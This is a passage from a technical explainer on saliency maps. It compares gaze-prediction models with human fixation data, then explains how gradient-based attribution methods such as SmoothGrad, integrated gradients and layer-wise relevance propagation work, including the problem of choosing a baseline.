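| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.78 may sound impressive, but a blob in the middle of every picture achieves it.

The best map also depends on the score, even when the true distribution of fixations is known, as Kümmerer and colleagues show in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*. For AUC, the best map is that distribution. For centre-corrected AUC, it is the distribution divided by the centre bias, and for correlation it is approximately the distribution blurred as much as the gaze heat map. A model can therefore drop in a ranking because its developers submitted a map suited to a different score.

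### Where contrast fails

Kerkouri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the 1998 model's maps and viewers' gaze on paintings, no better than that of a baseline map showing where people had looked in the other paintings. The model did better on centre-corrected AUC, scoring 0.62 against the baseline map's 0.50, so it captures something about the individual painting. The best gaze-trained network scored 0.65.

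The same recordings support the model's use of edges and contrast, but they also show the effect of faces, which it leaves out. Kerkouri and colleagues compared the places people fixated with a baseline made by laying eye movements from other paintings over the same picture. This controls for habits such as looking at the middle. Fixated places had more edges (an AUC of 0.63) and more contrast (0.60). Faces had a much larger effect. In paintings with faces, the faces covered 5% of the area and received 20% of the fixations, against 7% in the baseline. Within one second, 57% of viewers had fixated a face, compared with 17% in the baseline. The 1998 model can mark a face only if its colour, brightness or edges stand out.

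### Borrowing features from image classifiers

Some researchers added face detectors to contrast models, but nobody could write a detector for everything that people look at. A deep neural network could learn such features from recorded gaze, but there was too little gaze data to train one. Most datasets had 1,000 images or fewer, while a deep network can have millions of parameters.

Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge (2014), in *Deep Gaze I*, got around this by reusing an image classifier trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Its feature maps already responded to many kinds of object. The researchers removed its final three layers, which turn features into class scores, and left the rest unchanged. At each location in the image, their model computes a weighted sum of 256 feature maps. It then blurs the result, adds a map of centre bias, and converts the total into probabilities with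 a softmax over all locations. They fitted the weights, the blur and the strength of the centre bias to recorded fixations.

In Deep Gaze I, the most heavily weighted feature map responded to faces, the second to text, and the third to whatever stood out in the picture, including the target in a search display. The model accounted for 56% of what a map made from other people's gaze could predict beyond centre bias. The best earlier model, a smaller network trained only on gaze, accounted for 34%.

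This success could have come from the object features or from fitting the model to gaze data, which was never done with the 1998 model. In 2017, Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* by building two models that differ only in their features. DeepGaze II takes its features from a classifier. The other model uses 30 maps of brightness, colour and local contrast at five scales. Both models learned from the same gaze recordings, and both pass their features to the same kind of small network, which can combine the values at one place but can't learn new patterns across places.

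The results below are for the MIT1003 images. The second column gives the improvement over centre bias in bits per fixation, and the third gives it as a share of the improvement achieved by a map of other viewers' fixations.

| Model | Bits | Share | AUC | Centre-corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre bias | 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1998 model | 0.23 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Contrast features, trained on gaze | 0.45 | 37% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
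| DeepGaze II | 0.98 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Other viewers | 1.22 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Training on gaze doubled what contrast could predict, even though the contrast model has no orientation filters. Contrast therefore has more to do with gaze than the 1998 model's results suggest. Object features doubled the figure again, and this gain must come from the features because the two trained models are otherwise alike. The percentages would be somewhat lower today because Agrawal and colleagues have raised the estimates of how well other viewers predict gaze.

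The contrast model wrongly predicted fixations on the dark gap between two stacks of paper. It also predicted fixations on pale skin against a dark background, whether the skin belonged to a face or a hand, but people looked at the face. DeepGaze II predicted fixations on the text of an open book when people were looking at a padlock lying on the page. The contrast model did better than DeepGaze II on 94 of the 1,003 images, and it predicted about a quarter of all fixations better than either DeepGaze II or centre bias did. Kümmerer and colleagues conclude that DeepGaze II may give too little weight to contrast. The padlock is a weak example, because it is an odd object to find on a book as well as a patch of high contrast.

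### Pop-out displays

The early gaze-trained networks did worst on the displays for which the 1998 model was designed. He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, tested five models on 80 artificial displays in which one item stood out by its colour, orientation or another simple feature. They scored each model by how much brighter the target was than the rest of the map, in standard deviations. Two classical models, which use hand-written rules, scored 2.57 and 3.65. DeepGaze II scored 1.66, and two other deep networks scored 1.25 and 1.19.

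The classifier from which such networks take their features contained the information. In one of its middle layers, the ten best feature maps marked the target with an average score of 2.12, but the average fell to 0.38 in the last convolutional layer. He et al. suggest that the networks never learned to use pop-out because their training photographs showed everyday scenes rather than displays like these.

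Classical models did less well in a larger test. In *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?*, Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues (2020) ran 12 classical and 8 deep models on 2,514 grids of 49 items. They treated the brightest point of each map as the first fixation, blanked out a small disc around it, moved to the next brightest point, and counted the steps to the target. Within 100 steps, several classical models found over 90% of the targets, and DeepGaze II found close to 90%. Within 25 steps, most models missed more than half. In a similar but smaller set of displays, people found 98% of the targets and needed 13 fixations on average. Many models, including the 1998 one, had particular trouble with targets that differed in size, although the 1998 paper had reported that its model always selected these first.

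Kotseruba and colleagues also collected 2,001 photographs with an odd one out, such as one differently coloured flower among many. The best classical models made the odd object brighter than its neighbours in their saliency maps in 55% of cases, and the best deep models did so in 45%. Adding such photographs to the deep models' training data did not significantly improve their results. These tests all predate current gaze predictors, so they show a weakness of models from around 2018.

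### News photographs at home

Laboratory benchmarks use small groups of mostly young viewers. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, used webcams to record 2,993 American adults looking at news photographs at home for five seconds each. She scored two classical contrast models and four deep networks against these recordings and against 250 scenes from MIT1003. The bottom row of the table gives the scores for a map made from some viewers' gaze and tested against the gaze of others.

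| Map | MIT1003, AUC | Webcam, AUC | Webcam, centre-corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 0.828 | 0.715 | 0.502 |
| Classical models | 0.643–0.678 | 0.549–0.563 | 0.513–0.522 |
| Deep networks | 0.878–0.905 | 0.681–0.692 | 0.534–0.543 |
| Held-out viewers | 0.912 | 0.735 | 0.547 |

The classical models scored far below the centre map on MIT1003, but the 1998 model beat it in the 2017 comparison. This is probably mainly because Kümmerer and colleagues added a centre bias to every older model before scoring it, while Sirotkina scored the maps as released. A map based only on contrast does not inherently favour the middle of a picture. The networks' laboratory scores may also be too high, since three of the four had MIT1003 in their training data.

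On the webcam recordings, a centre map (a blob in the middle) scored higher than every model on plain AUC. Measurement error partly explains this, since the webcams were off by a median of 3.7 degrees, compared with 0.8 in the laboratory. But the centre map also scored highest among the tenth of viewers whose recordings were most precise, and Sirotkina concludes that its lead reflects how people look at news on their own screens.

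The centre-corrected scores are all close to chance, so they are easier to judge by comparison with a map made from other viewers' gaze. In a separate test, Sirotkina built such a map from the gaze of 256 people and measured its gain over the centre map. The deep networks achieved between 71% and 106% of that gain, and the classical models 28% and 49%. Of the properties she checked, closeness to the centre best predicted how bright a place was on the deep networks' maps, and local contrast best predicted it on the classical models' maps.

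### One map for every viewer

A predicted gaze map is the same for every viewer, but this turned out to have little effect on how well it predicts where people look. Maps that Sirotkina built from the gaze of a single group, such as older viewers, predicted where that group looked only marginally better than maps built from a mixed group did.

The groups differed more in how long they looked. In museum recordings, fixations averaged 397 milliseconds for visitors aged 75 and over and 324 for those aged 19 to 34, a difference of 23%. Children aged 3 to 6 fixated 18% longer than the young adults. In the webcam sample, fixations were 12% longer for Black viewers than for White viewers, and 8% longer for people with lower incomes than for those with higher incomes. On pictures about four political topics, fixations were 20% longer for people whose views leaned Republican than for those whose views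 leaned Democratic, but the gap was only 2% on pictures about immigration alone.

The museum result is more secure. It held at 18% among visitors over 75 who wore no glasses and whose calibration was accurate to one degree. In the webcam data, "time per fixation" runs from the start of one fixation to the start of the next, so it includes the time between fixations. When Sirotkina timed only the fixations themselves, the differences by age and race shrank to less than 2% and changed direction. The webcam data therefore show that some groups made fewer fixations in five seconds, but not that each fixation lasted longer. A laboratory sample of students did show a 12% difference in duration between Black and White viewers, but it included only 29 Black students and had an uncertainty range of 1% to 22%.

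Sirotkina describes these differences as a bias of the models. They also reflect a limit of the format, because a map of where people look contains no durations and would miss them even if it predicted every location perfectly. This matters because designers use such maps to decide where to put a headline or a brand. Sirotkina simulated a social media feed by cutting each recording off after 1.7 seconds. In that time, viewers aged 55 and over reached 14% fewer of the map's five top-ranked places than viewers aged 18 to 34.

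### Why a predicted gaze map does not explain a classifier

DeepGaze II contains most of an image classifier but lacks the layers that compute class scores. Its map, a bright patch over a photograph, predicts where people will look, though readers could easily mistake it for a picture of what the classifier uses. Suppose an engineer retrained only the classifier's class-score layers so that it recognised dog photographs by their lawns. The classifier would depend on the grass, but DeepGaze II's map would stay exactly the same, probably with its brightest patch on the dog's face. The weights that turn the classifier's features into a map are learned from records of human gaze, without using any class.

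He and colleagues found that training a classifier to predict gaze and training it to name scenes can change the same features in opposite directions. They retrained the last convolutional layer of one classifier twice on the same 6,107 photographs, once for each task. Before retraining, the ten feature maps that best matched fixations on people's heads had an average NSS of 1.21. Training on gaze raised this to 2.51, and training on scenes lowered it to 0.47. They also averaged all 512 feature maps in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer and compared the result with human fixations. The NSS was 0.12 when the classifier named the scene correctly and 0.11 when it was wrong, both close to chance. A plain average ignores how much each feature map counts towards a class, so this is only a rough guide to what the classifier used.

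Newer gaze predictors don't need a classifier. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, built DeepGaze MSDB on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to captions, and DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels. Only about 26,000 of the model's adjustable numbers are shared across all the gaze recordings, and fewer than 20 more describe a particular set of recordings, such as the strength of its centre bias and how widely fixations scatter around objects. Models trained on one set of recordings lost over 40% of their predictive gain when tested on another, and training on four other sets instead of one still left more than half of that loss. Refitting only the set-specific numbers recovered about three-quarters of what remained. A predicted gaze map therefore depends partly on the laboratory and viewers behind its training data, as well as on the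 photograph.

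## Gradient maps: sensitivity and contribution

A gradient map, unlike a predicted gaze map, starts from a classifier's score for one class and traces it back to the pixels. The best-known early version dates from 2013 and measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Many later methods instead measure contribution, by dividing the difference between the image's score and a baseline score among the pixels. The two measures can rank the same pixels quite differently.

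### The 2013 map

Simonyan and colleagues began with the simplest possible classifier, one whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

*S*(*I*) = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *b*

Here *I*₁ is the value of the first pixel and *w*₁ is its weight. Raising a pixel's value by 1 changes the score by that pixel's weight, so the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A pixel with a weight of −3 matters as much as one with a weight of 3.

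A convolutional network has no single weight for each pixel, because the score depends on the pixels in a much more tangled way. Close to one particular photograph *I*₀, however, a weighted sum is a good approximation:

*S*(*I*) ≈ *S*(*I*₀) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (*I*ᵢ − *I*₀ᵢ)

Each *w*ᵢ is now the slope of the score with respect to pixel *i*, measured at *I*₀. This linear approximation of the score is a first-order Taylor expansion. It works near *I*₀ because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance.

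Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass, which avoids changing every number in the photograph in turn and rerunning the network each time. The network first computes the score. The program then works back from the score layer by layer, multiplying the slopes of the steps according to the chain rule of calculus. Developers use the same procedure to adjust a network's weights during training. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) point out in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* that the training version stops just short of the pixels because training doesn't need to change the photograph. To make a saliency map, the program continues back to the pixels.

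The last step turns each pixel's three slopes into one brightness value. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest value, so a pixel on the red ball with slopes of 0.002 for red, −0.005 for green and 0.001 for blue gets a value of 0.005. Koh, Samek and colleagues (2016), in *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels*, tried the square root of the summed squares, which would be 0.0055 here, and the plain sum, which would be −0.002. Dropping the signs changes how the map looks and hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

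Simonyan and colleagues used their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to name an object and draw a box around it. The team sampled the object's colours from the brightest 5% of pixels on the map and the background's colours from the dimmest 30%. A segmentation program then divided the picture by colour, and the team drew a box around the largest connected piece. They did this for each of the classifier's five highest-scoring classes.

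Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The result was still notable because their network was trained only on image labels, without bounding boxes. It also beat the group's entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0%. The figure is hard to interpret as evidence about the map, because the result also depended on the colour segmentation, and some of the errors came from naming the wrong object. On a separate set of pictures, a single network of this kind left the right class out of its five guesses 17.7% of the time.

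### Sensitivity and contribution in four pixels

A classifier for four-pixel images can show how sensitivity and contribution differ. Suppose its score for one class is 3*a* + *b* − 2*c* + 0*d*, where each letter is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the image (0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 1.0), the score is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1.0 + 0 = 0.2.

A pixel's sensitivity is the size of its slope. Its contribution is the signed slope multiplied by the pixel's value minus the baseline value.

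| Pixel | Brightness | Sensitivity | Contribution against black | Contribution against mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| *b* | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| *d* | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The score is most sensitive to pixel *a*, but *a* is nearly black, so it adds little to the score compared with a black image. Pixel *b* adds the most. When the baseline is mid-grey, *a* has the largest contribution, and it is negative because a brighter *a* would raise the score and this one is darker than grey. Each column of contributions adds up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. A black image scores 0 and a grey one scores 1, so the totals are 0.2 and −0.8.

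Pixel *d*, the brightest in the image, gets zero in every column because the classifier ignores it. Pixel *c*, which the classifier does use, gets zero against the mid-grey baseline because it is the same shade. A reader who sees only the finished map cannot tell these two zeros apart.

Sensitivities show which small change would move the score most, while contributions measured against black show how the score came to be 0.2 rather than 0. Koh and colleagues make a related point about detecting objects. Whether a sum like this one is positive depends on the pixel values as well as the weights, and the gradient contains only the weights.

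### Why raw gradients look noisy

On a real photograph, a raw gradient map looks like static that gets denser around the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this may be because the slopes change sharply with tiny changes in pixel values. Suppose a score depends on a single pixel as *S*(*x*) = *x* + 0.001 × sin(1000*x*). The score never differs from *x* by more than 0.001, so its graph looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But its slope is actually 1 + cos(1000*x*), which swings between 0 and 2. A change in the pixel too small to see can therefore make the map show it as twice as important as it is, or not important at all.

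Classifiers have kinks rather than the waves in this example, because most contain many ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A tiny change to the picture can switch some of them on or off, which makes the slopes jump. To check whether this happens in practice, Smilkov and colleagues changed one picture in small steps into a copy with very faint random noise. The two pictures looked identical to people, and the network classified every picture in between correctly. Yet the slopes for the pixel they tracked changed a great deal, even relative to the largest slope in the image.

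Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes *n* copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ *M*(*x* + noiseⱼ)

*M* is the ordinary gradient map and *M̂* the smoothed one. With 50 noisy copies, the average slope in the example above would be close to 1, typically within about 0.1. On real photographs, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies. They thought the maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range.

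On a scale from 0 to 255, this noise has a standard deviation of 26 to 51, enough to make a photograph visibly grainy, whereas the experiment that motivated SmoothGrad used changes too small to see. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes the classifier's average behaviour on grainy versions of the photograph, which may differ from its behaviour on the photograph itself.

Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random pictures and found that SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than raw gradients. A network trained on noisy pictures also had cleaner maps, which fits their explanation. But they call that explanation a conjecture, and they accept that the speckle could faithfully describe what the network does, in which case averaging would hide part of it.

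*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) offers another explanation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same, so a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. Adding independent noise to every pixel makes neighbours less similar, and the importance spreads across the group.

Other researchers tried to sharpen the maps by changing how the backward pass treats each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was on when the network computed the score. Deconvolution, a slightly older method, lets a value through only if the value is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. It gave the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, but they change little when random numbers replace many of the network's trained weights.

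### Adding the same function to every score

Another difficulty is that a class score can change without changing the class's probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for car gave "dog" a probability of 0.88. Scores of 7, 5 and 2 give the same probability.

The amount added doesn't have to be the same for every picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function of the image, *g*(*x*), to every class score. In the probability of class *i*, the new term cancels:

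exp(*S*ᵢ + *g*) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ + *g*) = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ)

The classifier still makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every picture, but the gradient of each class score now includes the gradient of *g*. If *g* is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will probably dominate the map for every class, even though it has no effect on any prediction.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration of this kind to a convolutional network. The alteration makes the class scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer without changing the probabilities. A dishonest developer could use it to produce misleading maps.

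Ordinary training does not add such a function on purpose, and gradient maps of ordinary classifiers do tend to highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, since the predictions don't require it. They point out that a class score can also serve as a measure of how typical a picture is of its class. The gradient of a dog score then marks changes that would make the picture a more typical dog, whether or not they help to tell dogs from cats. To test this, they trained networks on a set of small pictures with 100 classes, adding a penalty that pushed this measure closer to the real distribution of pictures. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the measure away from the real distribution made the maps worse. This suggests that a gradient map can look like a dog because the network has learned what dogs look like,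 which is not quite the same as showing what the network used to classify the picture.

There are two simple ways to remove *g*. One is to map the difference between two class scores, such as dog minus cat, which cancels *g*. The other is to map the dog probability. Its slope is the probability multiplied by the difference between the dog score's slope and the probability-weighted average slope of all the scores. This difference also cancels *g*, but it shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain, and the map can again highlight places that matter only to other classes.

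*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient methods differ considerably between class scores and probabilities, and that maps of class scores locate the relevant region better.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can also miss pixels that matter. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network that computes min(1, *a* + *b*), the smaller of 1 and the sum of its two inputs. Suppose *a* and *b* measure how much fur is visible in two patches of a photograph, and either patch alone is enough to raise the dog score to its maximum of 1.

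At (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Hiding one patch also leaves the score at 1, because min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. In this situation, which researchers call saturation, both tests make the fur seem irrelevant even though the score would be 0 without any fur.

SmoothGrad doesn't solve the problem here. With 20% noise, the sum would fall below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000, so the average gradient over 50 copies would almost always be zero.

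Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by looking at more than one picture. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image *x*′, such as a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image *x*. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

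*F* is the output that the map explains, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the image fades in from black as α increases.

In the fur example, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the sum of the inputs at any point is 2α. Each input has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and a slope of 0 over the second half, where the score is flat. The average slope is therefore 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the path, so each gets a contribution of 0.5.

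The two contributions add up to 1, which is the score at (1, 1) minus the score at (0, 0). This property, called completeness, always holds for the exact integral, apart from some unusual functions that networks don't produce:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5% of the right value. Completeness lets users check the approximation. If the contributions don't add up to the right value, they need more steps. This checks only the arithmetic, since a method could pass by assigning the whole difference to one random pixel.

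Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of a large network as a photograph fades in from its baseline. The output for the correct class rises early and then stays nearly flat, so most of the contribution comes from very faint versions of the picture, which look nothing like the training photographs. Researchers still dispute whether a network's behaviour on such pictures should count as part of the explanation.

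Completeness does not determine how the change in score is split among the inputs either. Take the function min(*a*, *b*), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The score rises from 0 to 1, and *a* is the smaller value all along the straight path, so integrated gradients give *a* 1 and *b* 0. Another method from economics, the Shapley–Shubik value, switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the score over the possible orders. It gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference for one answer is "somewhat subjective".

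The original paper on integrated gradients argues that the straight path is the natural one because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and claims that no other path method does this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. They provide four sets of stronger requirements, each of which singles out integrated gradients. Anyone who accepts one of these sets has a reason to use the method, but which requirements to accept is a matter of choice.

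### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another way to divide up a score is to follow it back through the network and split it at every neuron. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed this in 2015 as layer-wise relevance propagation, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The relevance of the output is the class score. Each neuron then passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢₖ the weight of its connection to neuron *k*, then *i* supplies *z*ᵢₖ = *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢₖ. The basic rule is

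*R*ᵢ = Σₖ (*z*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *z*ₕₖ) × *R*ₖ

where the inner sum runs over all the neurons *h* that feed into *k*. The shares at each neuron add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At the pixels it still equals the class score. A positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

In the four-pixel classifier, the pixels contribute 0.3, 0.9, −1.0 and 0 to a score of 0.2. Pixel *b*'s share of the score is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so its relevance is 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. All four relevances match the pixels' contributions measured against a black baseline.

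This is no coincidence. In a network of ReLUs without added constants, an active neuron's output equals the sum of its inputs, so Σₕ *z*ₕₖ is simply *a*ₖ. Dividing the rule by *a*ᵢ then gives

*R*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ × (*R*ₖ/*a*ₖ)

which is the chain rule that backpropagation uses. The relevance of a pixel is therefore its value multiplied by its gradient, a quantity known as gradient × input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) made this connection for networks built from straight-line pieces, and Shrikumar and colleagues draw the consequence that the basic rule can't cure saturation. Smilkov and colleagues had listed relevance propagation among the methods meant to address it.

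Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. In the fur example, one network computes min(1, *a* + *b*) as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so no relevance reaches the inputs, provided that the program treats zero divided by zero as zero. A second network computes the same function as (*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which at (1, 1) is 2 − 1. The basic rule splits the score of 1 into relevances of 2 and −1 for the two parts, then divides each equally between the inputs, so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two networks' predictions agree for every picture, but the first network's map is blank and the second's matches integrated gradients.

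Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the map. Bach and colleagues wanted relevance to reflect what neurons pass to each other during classification, so differently wired networks can reasonably have different maps. A reader who cares only about how the output depends on the image has less reason to accept the difference.

Bach and colleagues presented relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. One popular variant adds a small number, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero. Another handles positive and negative inputs separately. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, passes back the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a baseline image. In the first version of the fur network, DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5 after a single backward pass.

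There is also evidence that these maps pick out pixels a classifier relies on. Koh and colleagues overwrote some pixels with random colours and measured the change in a classifier's average class score. Overwriting pixels on the outlines of objects lowered the score from 10.20 to 7.73, while overwriting the same number of pixels with the highest relevance lowered it to 1.73. The highest-relevance pixels often lay inside the object, on car windows or a cat's face. Versions of the method are still used on newer kinds of network. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) applies one to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches, and another to Mamba models, which process the patches as a sequence.

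### Choosing a baseline

The four-pixel example showed that changing the baseline can turn a contribution from positive to negative. In the fur example, changing it to mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), removes the contributions altogether. At this baseline the sum is already 1 and the score never changes along the path, so integrated gradients give both patches zero.

The most common baseline for photographs is a black image. Its best-known weakness is that black pixels always get a contribution of zero, because the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for them whatever the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a correctly classified killer whale whose black parts stay dark on the map. If the ball on the lawn were black, it would be dark on the map for "tennis ball", even if the classifier depended on it.

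Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline by comparing it with how people assign blame, which requires imagining what would have happened without the supposed cause. A black image stands for the absence of any object, and most classifiers give it a score near zero, so the contributions can account for almost the whole output. They add that a low score alone is not enough. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance might score zero for "elephant", but using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. On this view, the dark whale is not an error, because black pixels mean "nothing there" and so have nothing to contribute. But a classifier may well treat a black shape as evidence for a whale.

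Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised another problem with baselines in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights, predictions and raw gradients, but gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps for each.

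In the four-pixel classifier, subtracting 1 from every pixel turns the image into (−0.9, −0.1, −0.5, 0) and the score formula into 3*a* + *b* − 2*c* + 2, which still gives 0.2. Gradient × input now gives −2.7, −0.1, 1.0 and 0. These are the contributions of the original image against white, because zero now stands for white. The hidden baseline has changed from black to white without anybody choosing it. The same thing can happen in ordinary use. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each picture before training their network, so a baseline of zeros would mean that average image rather than black.

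When Kindermans and colleagues defined the baseline as the darkest pixel value in the data, the shift did not change the integrated gradients maps. They then added a checkerboard to every picture, again compensating in the first layer, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. A defender can reply that if they had also added the checkerboard to the baseline, *x* − *x*′ and the map would have stayed the same. This answers the objection in principle, but the user must then know every step of the preprocessing and what the baseline looks like as a picture.

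Researchers have proposed many alternatives to black. Most of those below come from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

| Baseline | How to make it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Fill the image with black, grey or another colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| Farthest image | Move every pixel value to the more distant end of its range | Contains a lot of information about the original |
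| Blurred copy | Blur the photograph heavily | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little |
| Random noise | Draw each pixel value at random | Some pixels match by chance and get almost zero |
| Training photographs | Average the results over many real pictures | Needs more computation |
| Opposite class | Use examples that lack the feature of interest | Requires a meaningful opposite |

With a blurred baseline, the inside of the red ball would probably be dim in the map, because blurring an evenly red area leaves it red. Expected gradients avoids a blind spot for any one colour by averaging over many training photographs as baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes such averages as a way to reduce dependence on a single baseline. But the user still has to choose which pictures to draw from, and the points along each path are blends of two photographs.

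The choice of baseline has large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 photographs with DiffID, a measure based on adding and removing the pixels that a map ranks highest. The score was 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's variant, which follows a different path from the baseline to the image, ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345.

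Scores based on removing pixels can't settle which baseline is best, because each removed pixel must be replaced with something, and choosing the replacement raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that the blurred baseline did especially well in tests where the removed pixels were also blurred. Baselines drawn from training photographs or random noise did well too, and the article doesn't say which baseline is best.

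Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background, they choose black. For DNA, where a string of zeros means nothing, they use typical letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence. They also regard the lack of a baseline in plain gradients as a limitation, because a slope describes the model's behavior only close to one picture. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the comparison clear. The same paper warns against baselines that could never occur, such as an average state that a physical system never reaches.

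*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies this reasoning to microscope slides of tissue. The classifier works on numerical summaries of small patches. An all-zero summary may have a meaning of its own, and the dataset average leans towards the more common class, so the paper explains a tumour slide by comparing it with patches from slides without tumours. This suits a pathologist who wants to know what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue. Finding what distinguishes one type of tumour from another would require patches of the other type.

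In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that its results have meaning only relative to them. They cite an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes such maps. For integrated gradients, the baseline and the path belong on the checklist, and a reader also needs to know whether the map divides up a class score or a probability.

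## Maps read from inside the network: class activation and attention

Gradient maps give every pixel its own value, which makes them detailed but speckled, and the maps for two classes can be hard to tell apart. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) shows guided backpropagation maps of a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look almost the same. A class activation map uses the feature maps of a late layer of the network. It has far fewer values than the photograph has pixels, but the map for "tiger cat" marks the cat and the map for "boxer" marks the dog.

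### Class activation mapping

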